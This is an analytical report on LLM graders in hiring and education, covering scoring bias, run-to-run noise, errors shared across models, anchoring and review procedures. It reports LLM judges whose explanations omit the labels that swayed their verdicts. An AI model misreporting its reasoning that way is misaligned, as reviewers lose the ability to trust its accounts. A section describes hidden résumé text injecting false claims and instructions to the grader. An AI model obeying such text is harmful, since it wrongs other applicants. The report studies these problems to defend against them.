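The two kinds of error affect different parts of an essay score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compares five open models' scores with human scores on three large collections of student essays. The table gives results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, when the prompt named the traits and the 1–5 scale but didn't describe the levels. The first four rows come from essays by learners of English, and the last comes from a different collection, by students of English as a foreign language.

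| Trait | Average difference from the human score | Quadratic weighted kappa | Essays needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 70 to 85 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 10 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Conventions, such as spelling | −1.05 | 0.22 | 5 |
| Content | +0.18 | 0.39 | 95 to 100 |

Agreement was lowest on grammar, even though grammar looks easier to check than content because a reader can point to an error. This was largely because the model scored grammar a full point lower than people did. On content, its average score was almost right, but it scored some essays too high and others too low.

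Kucia and colleagues found the number of essays in the last column by starting with five essays and drawing 10,000 random resamples from them. If the middle 95% of the resampled averages lay on one side of zero, they counted the difference as detected. If not, they added five more essays and repeated the test. With the full rubric in the prompt, detecting a difference on content took 340 essays in one part of the collection, while more than 6,000 weren't enough in the other. The average difference there had shrunk to 0.02, so failing to detect it isn't alarming in itself. But kappa was only 0.41, which shows that a model can agree poorly with people even when it is neither strict nor lenient on average.

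With five essays, you may be able to tell that a model is strict, but you can't measure how strict it is. If the gap between the model's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across essays, the average gap over five essays has a margin of error of about half a point. With 100 essays, the margin is about 0.12 points.

Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive errors when the meaning is clear. Their prompts also left out the writers' ages and first languages, so the models may have applied a native speaker's standard. Adding full descriptions of the levels hardly helped, as the model was still about a point too harsh on both grammar and conventions. If a job doesn't require polished English, the employer can avoid the problem by leaving grammar out of the rubric.

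The human scores are also open to question. Each essay had a single reference score, so Kucia and colleagues couldn't measure how much people disagreed. On essays by American schoolchildren, the correlation with word count was 0.71 for the human scores and 0.47 for the model's. Perhaps the raters gave length too much credit, though longer essays may well be better.

The models in that study are old and open. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models, including some newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 977 Brazilian practice essays with a maximum of 1,000 points, 11 of the 12 models gave lower scores on average than the human graders. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56, so an employer who compared only correlations wouldn't have noticed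 the 219-point gap between the most lenient and strictest models.

Sunkavalli also used 1,400 American essays that two trained raters had each scored. The raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale. All 11 models tested on these essays were stricter than the raters on each of the four tasks, by 1% to 42% of the scale. The best models' rankings of the essays correlated with one rater's at .51 to .69, depending on the task, which was nearly as high as the correlation between the two raters (.62 to .77). So the models were much closer to trained people on which essays were better than on what score they deserved. The models had to reply in at most 100 tokens, which left them little room to reason first, and a set-up that asks for reasons might do better.

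With a cutoff, strictness turns directly into rejections. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap models. Essays that passed on the human score but failed on the model's made up 56% of the total. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to correct the rest:

corrected score = model's score + (average human score − average model score)

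Wrongful failures fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the essays were still on the wrong side of the cutoff. Some of these mismatches may be due to errors in the human scores, which came from online correction services. A single correction also can't fix a model that scores strong essays more harshly than weak ones, as all 11 models did on two of the four American tasks.

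The same model can score more generously than people on one task and more strictly on another, even with similar rubrics. In the hiring study, all six models, including GPT-5, gave written reasoning a higher average (3.12 to 3.38 out of 5) than the human raters did (2.88). On the interview answers in the same study, GPT-5 scored all four reasoning criteria slightly lower than people did.

Sometimes the strictness comes from the scoring rule. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model grade AI-written research plans. A plan meets a criterion only if the grader finds that the relevant part violates none of seven guidelines, which include being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. If a grader wrongly reported a violation of each guideline 5% of the time, and these errors were independent, a faultless passage would pass only about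 70% of the time (0.95⁷). The researchers use the scores to train a model, so they accept imperfect scores that point in the right direction. False violations are a more serious problem when they lower a job applicant's score.

### Scoring fellowship applications

Staff at Purdue University in the US used a model's scores to help choose students for a summer research fellowship in 2026. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes the process. About 3,000 people applied, and eligibility rules such as a minimum grade average reduced the pool to about 1,200. GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining applicant's statement of purpose from 0 to 3 on six criteria. For every score, it had to mention strengths and weaknesses and quote short excerpts from the statement. Scoring all the statements took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

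The programme had previously spent weeks recruiting and training a team of human graders. This time, one coordinator reviewed the results in order of total score and flagged promising applicants in about four hours. Aggarwal and colleagues found the excerpts to be the most useful part of the design, because the coordinator could check a score against the quoted passage without rereading the statement.

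They stress that the scores did not shortlist anyone directly. But four hours for 1,200 statements is 12 seconds each, which is enough time for the coordinator to check some excerpts but not to read statements of 500 to 2,000 words in full. Applicants near the bottom of the list probably got very little attention, so the model's score influenced who received a proper human reading.

It is unknown how well those scores matched human judgement. The coordinator scored about three statements at each of three levels, and the team adjusted the prompt until the model reproduced the coordinator's scores. This shows only that the prompt fits the statements used to tune it. Aggarwal and colleagues call the comparison informal and plan a proper one.

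They did compare GPT-5.2's totals with those of GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. For applicants to whom GPT-5.2 gave at least 13 of the 18 points, the highest and lowest of the three totals differed by about 2 points or less on average. For applicants to whom it gave fewer than 10, the average gap was 4 points or more. GPT-4o tended to be more lenient or inconsistent with weak statements. If the same holds for an employer with a cutoff in the lower part of the scale, the choice of model would matter most for the applicants the employer might reject.

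The rubric changed a good deal. The 2024 version, written for people, reserved the top motivation level for applicants with "contagious enthusiasm". The middle levels of the 2026 version depend on whether the statement mentions the applicant's interest in science, their motivation to continue, or both. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the model did better with observable criteria like these and that the coordinator could verify its scores more easily.

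Some of the rewriting also changed what the rubric rewards. For initiative, the old version considered what an applicant's campus offered, so a student at a small college could reach the top level through a project with one faculty member. The new version gives the top level to applicants who look for opportunities outside their home institution. This is easier to confirm, but it may penalize students who couldn't afford to go elsewhere. The top level for reflection now requires a prolonged personal challenge "due to societal issues". A reviewer can also find this in the text, but it isn't obvious that this criterion identifies better researchers.

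### The memo criterion

Under the narrow wording, the memo earns its 15 points if it names a rejected alternative and gives a reason for rejecting it. Suppose one memo contains this passage:

> I considered loading both lists into a database. The files are small, so a database would have added something to install and maintain without making the merge noticeably faster.

This is a clear pass. The alternative is the database, and the reason is the extra maintenance for no gain in speed. A second candidate writes:

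> I stored the customers in a dictionary because it is fast and easy to read.

This sentence clearly fails, even if the choice was sensible, because it defends what the candidate did without naming an alternative the candidate rejected. A model that gives it 15 points has probably scored the general quality of the explanation, and a reviewer can show the mistake by asking where the alternative is.

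The third memo is harder:

> Matching customers by name would have been simpler, but I matched them by email address, which is more robust.

One careful reader passes it, because it names an alternative (matching by name) and gives a reason (email is more robust). Another fails it, because it calls email "more robust" without explaining why. Both have read the same sentence correctly and could cite it as evidence. If this memo belonged to the candidate who scored 80 earlier, the second reading would lower the total to 65 and the company would reject them.

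The company can settle the case by requiring the reason to name a consequence for the program, its users or the people who maintain it. "More robust" then fails, while "because two customers can have the same name" passes. The company has to tell candidates about this requirement before they write. It should also give both the model and the human raters the disputed sentence, with its verdict and an explanation. The explained examples in the hiring study suggest that this would help the model.

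This criterion doesn't measure prose quality, so a clumsy sentence with the right content should still earn all 15 points. A model that scores all the criteria together may let the prose affect the content score, which is a form of halo effect. In Sunkavalli's test of six low-priced models, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect.

Even the memo that clearly passes may give a false reason. The candidate rejected the database because the files are small. If the reviewer opens the two lists and finds several million rows in each, that reason is false, but the memo still meets the criterion as written. The company could require the reason to be true, which the reviewer can check here by counting the rows. If it requires the reason to be good, the reviewer has to make a judgement again, and two engineers may disagree about whether several million rows justify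 a database.

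## Noise, shared errors and manipulation

A model can give the same submission two different scores even when the rubric and prompt haven't changed. The best-known case involves a résumé rather than a work sample. In *HackerRank open sourced its ATS. My resume scored 90/100. Oh wait 74/100*, Kinsky (2026) tested a résumé screener that HackerRank had published as open-source code. (An ATS, or applicant tracking system, is software employers use to manage applications.) His résumé scored 90 out of 100. After he deleted some leftover debugging messages and ran the program again, it scored 74.

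### One résumé, 100 scores

Kinsky then ran the program 100 times on the same file. The scores ranged from 66 to 99, and with a cutoff of 85 he would have failed 65% of the time. Two runs would have given the same pass-or-fail result only about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

The program turns the PDF into text, uses six model calls to extract sections such as education and work history, adds information from the applicant's GitHub page, and then passes everything to the model for grading. The temperature was 0.1, close to the minimum. Pinggy's *HackerRank Open-Sourced Its ATS* (2026), a software company's blog post, suggests that the scores still varied because a small difference in an early extraction can affect the grading. It also cites another user's six runs at a lowered temperature, which scored between 27 and 34.

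In *The HackerRank Open-Source ATS Didn't Have a Bug*, Sullivan, who works for Workera, a company that sells skills assessments, reports that scores were much steadier in some categories than in others. Technical skills got 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs, because the model only had to check whether the résumé listed particular technologies. Scores for personal projects varied a lot, because the model had to judge how complex a project was, and even a detailed rubric didn't settle that. Projects and open-source contributions together make up 65% of the score, so most of the points depend on judgments of this kind.

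The program gave both a principal engineer and an intern 25 out of 25 for work experience on every run. An employer who tested the program only for repeatability would rate this category the best, even though its scores are useless for choosing between the two. If everyone gets these 25 points, a cutoff of 85 out of 100 is in effect a cutoff of 60 out of the other 75.

A stronger model narrowed the spread, but Sullivan reports that the résumé still failed 28% of the time at a cutoff of 60. The small model had never scored it below 66, so the stronger one also gave it considerably lower scores. An employer that switched models and kept its cutoff at 85 would probably have rejected Kinsky almost every time.

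HackerRank's chief technology officer, who wrote the program, replied on Hacker News (sp2hari, 2026) that neither HackerRank nor its customers use it to screen applicants for open roles. It ranked the 50,000 to 60,000 internship applications that HackerRank gets each year, so that staff knew which to read first. The published version defaults to gemma3:4b, a small model that runs on most laptops, while HackerRank scored its real applicants with a top Gemini model. Kinsky's 66 to 99 therefore came from a demonstration set-up and doesn't show how HackerRank's own applicants fared.

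sp2hari also wrote that some variation is "expected" from a language model, and that the remedy was a very low cutoff, around 10 or 20. Staff ignored the applications below it and read the others, more than 40,000 of them, which could leave as many as 20,000 unread. A low cutoff does protect someone like Kinsky, whose scores never came near 20. It doesn't make the scores any steadier, and an applicant who averages 21 can still lose out by chance.

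The experiment can't show that the score has no reliability at all, as Sullivan concludes, because reliability also depends on how much applicants differ, and all 100 runs used the same résumé. If the scores follow a normal curve, a range of 33 points over 100 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 6.6. If applicants' true scores had a standard deviation of 12, reliability would be 144 / (144 + 44), or about .77. The program could then separate strong applicants from weak ones fairly well, but not applicants just above the cutoff from those just below it.

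### Hiring platforms and interview answers

Similar problems turned up in commercial products. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested the recruitment platforms Talenteria and Manatal in early 2026. It created ten identical listings for each of two jobs and applied once to each listing, using one CV per job. On Talenteria, the CV for the legal officer job scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the CV for the technologist job scored between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a 28% match.

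The group then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. The legal officer's scores fell both above and below that cutoff, but the software also failed to apply the rule consistently. It rejected two technologists who had scored 2.83 and didn't reject others with the same score. A legal officer with a 7 got no decision. Reviewers should also check what the software did with the scores, because checking the scores alone would miss this kind of fault.

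Privacy International tested Talenteria's and Manatal's products using free trials. Identical scripted answers in Talenteria's AI video interviews for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0. In some sessions, the AI interviewer repeated a question or stalled until the candidate prompted it, so the sessions weren't quite identical. Talenteria replied that it has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and changed its scoring, so the results may not describe the current version. Manatal didn't reply.

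The vendor HR Avatar warns in a sample report, *Test Results and Interview Guide* (2026), that scores from a language model aren't precisely repeatable and that employers should never compare them with hard cutoffs.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a preprint, describes a test of nine models on ten answers to common interview questions, such as how the candidate dealt with a conflict. The models rated each answer 10 to 50 times for a given employer and seniority, on five levels from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The middle level, "Leaning Hire", made up 77.2% of the 4,600 ratings. None was "No Hire", and only 0.43% were "Strong Hire". In 62% of the combinations of model, answer, employer and seniority, the model gave the same rating every time.

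Even so, the intraclass correlation between repeated ratings was as low as 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and only GPT-5.4 Pro did well, at 0.85. A low value can simply mean that a model rates nearly every answer alike, as with the free-writing questions in Lin's experiment. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, reached only 0.34, and its average rating barely changed from one question to the next.

These figures give an employer only limited evidence. The ten answers come from a popular collection of recommended answers, so they may really be similar in quality, and no human rated them. The prompt named the five levels but didn't describe them or list any criteria, so this was open-ended evaluation. The preprint claims that the same answer got different ratings depending on the question, but its example compares different answers to different questions. Its firmest result is that ratings depended on the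 model. GPT-5.4 Pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, and GPT-5.4 mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time.

Clear yes/no criteria produce steadier verdicts. *SWE Atlas* found that 99.2% of verdicts on such criteria stayed the same over five runs. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, which, like Perplexity's Decider, returns only probabilities. Over five runs on the yes/no chemistry criteria, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. They also ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on criteria with ordered levels, and it gave the same verdict both times in 71 of 82 cases. The comparison between the two kinds of criteria is loose because the models were different.

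### What averaging can remove

The simplest remedy for noise is to score each submission several times and take the average. How well this works depends on how closely the errors of the different runs are related. Suppose the error in each run has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two runs have correlation r. The average of k runs then has an error variance made up of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

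error variance = [k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The error is the gap between the model's score and the score that a correct reading of the rubric would give. Part of the error varies from run to run, and averaging repeated runs reduces only this part. The other part stays the same, for example if the model always accepts "more robust" as a reason although the company has decided that it isn't one. For repeated runs of one model, r is the share of the error variance that comes from this constant part.

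With s = 9, the following error remains, in points:

| Number of runs | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.9 | 7.0 |

Averaging four runs halves the error if the runs' errors are independent. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.6, averaging four runs reduces the error by only 1.5 points, and adding another 12 runs reduces it by just 0.4 more. If a candidate for the customer-list job has a correct score of 72 and the cutoff is 70, a single run would fail her about 41% of the time. An average of four runs would fail her 33% of the time if the errors are independent and 40% of the time if r is 0.6.

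A company can't find r by rerunning the model, because the constant part of the error is the same in every run. Kinsky's 100 runs, for example, measured only the part that varies. To find r, the company has to compare the model's average score with correct scores, which in practice means scores from careful people.

Averaging several runs would have made the verdict on his résumé more consistent without improving his chances. If his scores follow a normal curve, failing 65% of the time means his average was below 85. He would then fail about 78% of the time on an average of four runs, and about 94% of the time on an average of 16. More runs with the same small model can't show whether its average was a fair assessment of him.

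One low score in Privacy International's tests may well reflect a constant error. A screening question the group set up on Talenteria asked which programming languages the candidate knew, and the expected answer included Java and C#. The test candidates named Rust, C++, Python and others, and got 1 star out of 4 because their answer left out two expected languages and included some that weren't on the list. The group argues that a technical recruiter would have seen a capable programmer. Talenteria replied that such questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence. The low score is right if the job requires Java, but if it requires someone who can learn Java quickly, the expected answer is wrong and averaging repeated scores won't correct the error.

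For yes/no criteria, a majority vote across runs takes the place of an average. If a model gets a criterion right in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right about 97% of the time. If it gets a difficult criterion right in only 40% of runs, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

Sullivan recommends averaging scores and reporting a band instead of a single number, since a score of 83 with a standard error of 9 isn't meaningfully different from an 85. A band is useful for deciding whose work a person should read. But a band calculated from repeated runs covers only error that varies between runs, so a candidate can have a narrow band around the wrong score.

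### Why a second model is a weak check

Asking a second model to score the same work may not reveal the first model's constant errors, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven sets of material with ordered levels, 84 in all, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. Two strict models will often give the same low score by coincidence, so the researchers calculated how often each model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. This gave an expected match rate of 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, 86.5% of verdicts matched, compared with an expected 47.9%.

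If the Decider made 100 mistakes like these, a second model would agree with about 86 and flag the other 14. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes and 79.8% of the Decider's. The median verdict of a panel of models was never significantly more accurate than the best single model on it.

Confident mistakes are the hardest to catch, so these percentages are close to a worst case. Across all of Jev's mistakes, repeats exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 points on the learner essays. Some of the mistakes may be defensible readings, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on material with several human raters were on items where the raters had disagreed with each other.

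On all seven sets, the models also agreed more with one another than with people. On the learner essays, their average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why. The models may share training data or read criteria too literally, or the criteria may leave out conventions that the human raters knew. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025), a study of résumé screening, likewise found that models' judgements diverged substantially from those of human experts.

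Disagreement between two models is a good reason for a person to check a score. But a company that reviews only disagreements will miss most of the errors the models share, because agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

Shared errors also affect people who apply to several employers. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about 6% of people who apply to all four get four rejections. If all four use the same score and the same cutoff, 50% do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) published an interview with researchers who looked for this pattern in data from pymetrics, a company whose assessments many employers used. Among applicants to four positions, 10% were rejected everywhere, substantially more than independent decisions would produce. But in an earlier study of 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, the rate was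 very close to what independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics assessments are games rather than work samples, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to rubric scores, but the same pattern could appear if many employers bought the same grader and set similar exercises.

### Models that see an earlier score

A second score is even less useful if the model is given the first one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored the texts from 0 to 5, and a text needed a 4 to be accepted. One version of the prompt also labelled the text a revision and included its attempt number and previous score. That score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

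Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which cut the share of texts they accepted by 22 and 14 percentage points. Averaged over the models, the effect was about 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. This information may therefore affect the score of a memo more than that of a program.

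In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's score fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the models didn't simply move towards the earlier score. Since every earlier score was low, the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would raise scores. Some of the drop may come from the word "revision", because the prompt that mentioned a revision without a score also lowered some models' scores.

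A separate test more closely resembles using a second model to check the first. GPT-4.1 reviewed business messages that an older model had labelled wrongly. It gave the correct label for 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the older model's label and 11.3% when it could.

Telling the model to ignore the earlier score doesn't reliably stop that score from influencing it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning and an instruction to reason step by step, both with GPT-4.1. On a summary, the drop was 0.43 points with neither, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the reasoning instruction. But on the business messages, the warning prevented the loss of accuracy. When the company asks a second model about a submission, or asks the same model to reconsider after a complaint, it is safer to send the rubric and the work without the first score or the comments that justified it. The same precaution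 makes sense for people, who are also prone to anchoring.

### Tailored text and hidden text

Applicants can raise a score without doing better work. The mildest way is to use the words the grader is looking for. Privacy International had ChatGPT write a CV for each job in the language of the job description, and submitted it without corrections. The technologist version still had an unfilled placeholder where the degree should have been. On Talenteria, it scored 4.57 in all but one application and 4.4 in the other, while the human-written CV never scored above 3.3. On Manatal, it scored as high as 78%, compared with 28% for most of the human-written ones.

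The group calls this "AI favouritism", but suggests that keyword matching may be the reason. Its test can't separate the two explanations because the AI-written CVs were also full of phrases from the job description. The test also used only one CV of each kind per job.

*Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) used real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT. Three open models rewrote the résumés to fit a posting, and a measure of similarity between résumé and posting stood in for the employer's screening software. In a pool of 20 candidates, one round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five.

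A check of every rewritten sentence against the original résumé flagged 37% to 74% as unsupported. Removing or replacing the flagged text undid nearly all of the apparent improvement, yet more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. Fact-checking therefore catches invented text without restoring the original ranking, though that ranking wasn't necessarily right either, since it rested on the same similarity measure. A model that scores against a rubric uses more information than similarity, so it may be harder to manipulate, but Pappalardo didn't test one.

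Writing to the rubric can be legitimate in a work sample. The company with the customer lists tells candidates that the memo must name a rejected alternative, so those who name one are following instructions. But a language model can supply a plausible alternative that the candidate never considered, and the memo will still earn its 15 points. An engineer can ask the candidate about the alternative afterwards. Claims about the program are easier to check, because someone can run it. If a candidate writes in a code comment that the program reports broken rows, the comment should earn nothing unless the program does so.

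Hidden text is a more serious problem. A file can contain text that a person doesn't see on the page but that the software extracts and passes to the model. This text might include false claims about the applicant or instructions to the grader. Pinggy describes a security report about HackerRank's program in which hidden claims of internships and open-source work brought a résumé with two beginner projects to a total of 91. The person who filed the report had expected a negative total.

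A total of 91 for two beginner projects is alarming, but the true effect of the hidden text may be smaller than reported because the starting scores were expected rather than measured. Part of the reported gain came from the work experience score, which rose from an expected 0 or so to 25, but Sullivan says the program gave 25 even to an intern. A proper test would score the same résumé many times with and without the hidden text.

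The most direct defence is to make sure the model receives what a person would see. The company can extract the text from an image of each page, or compare the extracted text with the visible page and send any mismatch to a reviewer. Templates and file converters can also leave stray text behind, so the company should ask the candidate about a mismatch before concluding that they cheated.

The security report also pointed out that the limits on points existed only in the prompt. If a program accepts only the rubric's levels and adds up the points itself, the total can't be impossible, though the model could still give the top level to a false claim. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore instructions in the submission may help, but warnings about earlier scores had mixed results, which is a reason not to rely on this.

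Scoring as much as possible without a model limits the damage further. In the customer-list exercise, tests determine 60 of the 100 points, and text written to persuade the model can't change their results. A candidate whose program fails on both correct output and malformed input can get at most 40 points from the other criteria, far below the cutoff of 70. For those 40 points, the model should have to cite a passage or a line of code for each level it gives, and a reviewer should check that the citation is visible in the document as the candidate's readers would see it. If it isn't, either the model invented it or the text was hidden.

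## Checking a single score

A reviewer is a person who checks the model grader's score. Suppose an engineer at the company with the customer lists is reviewing the score of the candidate who got 80. The model's comment describes the program as clean and the memo as well argued. She may agree with it and still not know whether the candidate earned the points, because the comment doesn't show which parts of the files the model used or which version of the rubric it applied.

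### What a checkable score record contains

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) proposes that a grading system should give the instructor scores, reasons for each criterion, feedback for the student, confidence estimates and a record of changes. An employer needs somewhat more, because a reviewer may have to reproduce a score months later if a rejected candidate complains.

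| Item | In the example | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The files as the candidate sent them, and the text the model received | Part of the memo may never have reached the model |
| Task and rubric, with version | The version in which the memo's reason must name a consequence | An older version may have accepted "more robust" |
| Level on each criterion | Five levels | Errors can cancel out in a total |
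| Cited evidence | File and line numbers, or a quoted sentence | Otherwise she has to search from scratch |
| Test logs | Commands, software versions, expected and actual output | The test may be at fault, not the program |
| Model, prompt and settings | Model version, full prompt, temperature, the result of every run | The same rubric can give different scores under another prompt |

The last row is easy to neglect. Sapkota and Murshed had six set-ups of recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, grade a discrete mathematics exam with seven open questions. Most set-ups graded 28 students. Each used the same rubric twice, once with a strict prompt and once with a prompt that was generous with partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals differed from the human totals by an average of 12.7 points with the strict prompt and 8.0 with the generous one, and the average error fell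 in all six set-ups. Gemini's correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, but with so few students that could easily be chance. A record that listed only the model and the rubric would omit the change of prompt that reduced the error.

The same experiment shows why the record should include the text the model received. Gemini sometimes couldn't find the file with the students' answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave unacceptable results until the researchers split the file into three parts. An instructor would probably notice if a whole class had strange scores, but a reviewer with only one applicant's score has nothing to compare it with.

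The confidence estimate is the item a reviewer needs least. Models make confident mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models usually make the same ones.

### Why an explanation doesn't prove the score

The reason a model gives for a score may have played no part in producing it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the score. They can't observe the cause directly, so they change something that shouldn't matter, such as a label, and check whether the score changes and whether the explanation mentions the label.

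Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six older models. Each model chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or of two pieces of creative writing, and gave a short reason. The researchers dated one text 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. They used 100 pairs of each kind. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950. On the creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its reasons.

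Two other models mentioned the date more often on the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the creative writing, where a date has even less to do with quality, Gemma never mentioned the date, and its choices still shifted by 31 points.

The date isn't entirely irrelevant to a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. The models also had to give their choice before the reason and keep the reason short, so it is less surprising than it sounds that their reasons left out the label. And these were pairwise choices without a rubric, which leave more room for a stray label to affect the result than a yes/no question about one sentence in a memo. Even so, the result shows that an employer can't conclude that a candidate's university made no difference just because a model's explanations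 don't mention it.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, look at the explanations as well as the verdicts. Their models compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that copies sentences from the source. The researchers hid the labels, showed the true ones, swapped them, or attached a credible-looking badge with no information in it. A grader passes their test if

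probability of a verdict, given the texts and the label = probability of that verdict, given the texts alone

and if the explanation is equally unaffected. To measure changes in wording, they turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the distance between the versions with and without swapped labels. They did this only where the verdict had stayed the same, so any change was in the justification alone. They report that misleading labels and empty badges substantially affected the models' verdicts and explanations.

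Their remedy is to have the model first write a note on each criterion, with quotations from the source, which it can't edit afterwards. The model then scores from the notes alone, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the ranking. Tapwal and colleagues report that this made both verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to labels. The method resembles the two-call scoring by Wang and colleagues described earlier, except that their second call also included the original answer. Scoring from the notes alone makes it easier to trace a score to its evidence, but the model can't go back for a sentence it missed when writing the notes. A label could also affect which sentences the model quotes.

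Letting a model reason at length doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how it reached a score either. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues in which leading reasoning models often didn't mention a hint that had clearly influenced their answers.

In hiring, one such cue is the applicant's name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) had models summarise synthetic résumés under different names. The name-linked differences were mainly in the summaries' evaluative wording rather than in the facts taken from the résumés, and they made later hiring judgements less stable. The company should therefore remove names and universities before scoring, and the engineer should ignore adjectives in the model's comments.

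How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on the criterion. If the memo contains a sentence that names a rejected alternative and a consequence, the candidate has earned the 15 points, whatever led the model to award them. The engineer can use the explanation to find that sentence and then judge it herself. For "Readable structure", there is no such sentence to check, so she can only compare her own judgement with the model's.

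A model may search more thoroughly for evidence in one candidate's work than in another's, even when the evidence it finds supports each level it assigns. A reviewer can't detect this by checking a single score, because doing so requires comparing many candidates.

### Which criteria decide the result

The engineer doesn't have to check all five criteria with equal care. Changing one level at a time from the candidate's 80 points gives:

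| If the model was wrong about | New total | Result at a cutoff of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output (40 becomes 0) | 40 | Fail |
| Readable structure (15 becomes 0) | 65 | Fail |
| The memo (15 becomes 0) | 65 | Fail |
| Malformed input (10 becomes 0) | 70 | Pass, with nothing to spare |
| Own tests (0 becomes 10) | 90 | Pass |

Output, structure and the memo are the deciding criteria, meaning that a wrong level on any one of them would change the result. For a candidate who has passed, a criterion decides if

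points awarded on the criterion > total − cutoff

which here means more than 10 points. For a candidate who has failed, the engineer looks at the points the model withheld:

points withheld on the criterion ≥ cutoff − total

A candidate with 65 could be the victim of a single mistake on any criterion where the model withheld 5 points or more.

Errors can also combine. Once the engineer has run the tests and confirmed the 40 points for output and the 10 for malformed input, the candidate has 50 points and needs 20 more to pass. Structure and the memo are worth 15 each, and the candidate's own tests are worth 10. If each of these is all or nothing, the candidate needs any two of the three. The score for the candidate's own tests therefore matters, even though it is 0 and changing it alone could not cause a rejection. If the memo and those tests should both get full points, the candidate has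 75 and passes even with 0 for structure.

She should run the company's tests first, because they carry the most points and require the least judgement. Then she can look for the sentence in the memo and for the candidate's own tests. She should check structure last, because it takes the longest to assess and is the most likely to cause disagreement, and by then the result may no longer depend on it.

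Working out which criteria decide the result requires the model's levels, which the engineer shouldn't see yet. A program can do the calculation and give her only the names of the criteria to score. But if she knows that the memo decides the result and that the candidate passed, she can infer that the model gave the memo the points. The program should therefore hide the total and add one or two criteria that don't decide the result. In this case, it could give her all three criteria that involve judgement.

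### The review, step by step

1. Score the deciding criteria blind, that is, without seeing the model's levels or comments. For criteria that tests settle, run the tests. For the others, enter a level and the line or passage that supports it. The software should then lock these entries.
2. Reveal the model's levels and its cited evidence.
3. Confirm that each piece of cited evidence exists and that it supports the level. A program can do the first part for quotations by searching the submission for the exact words. Only a reader can do the second.
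4. Look for evidence the model missed, especially where it gave a low level.
5. Add up the points again from the rubric's weights.
6. Record either agreement or a change. For a change, give the criterion, the evidence and the reason, and keep the model's level and the blind level next to the final one.

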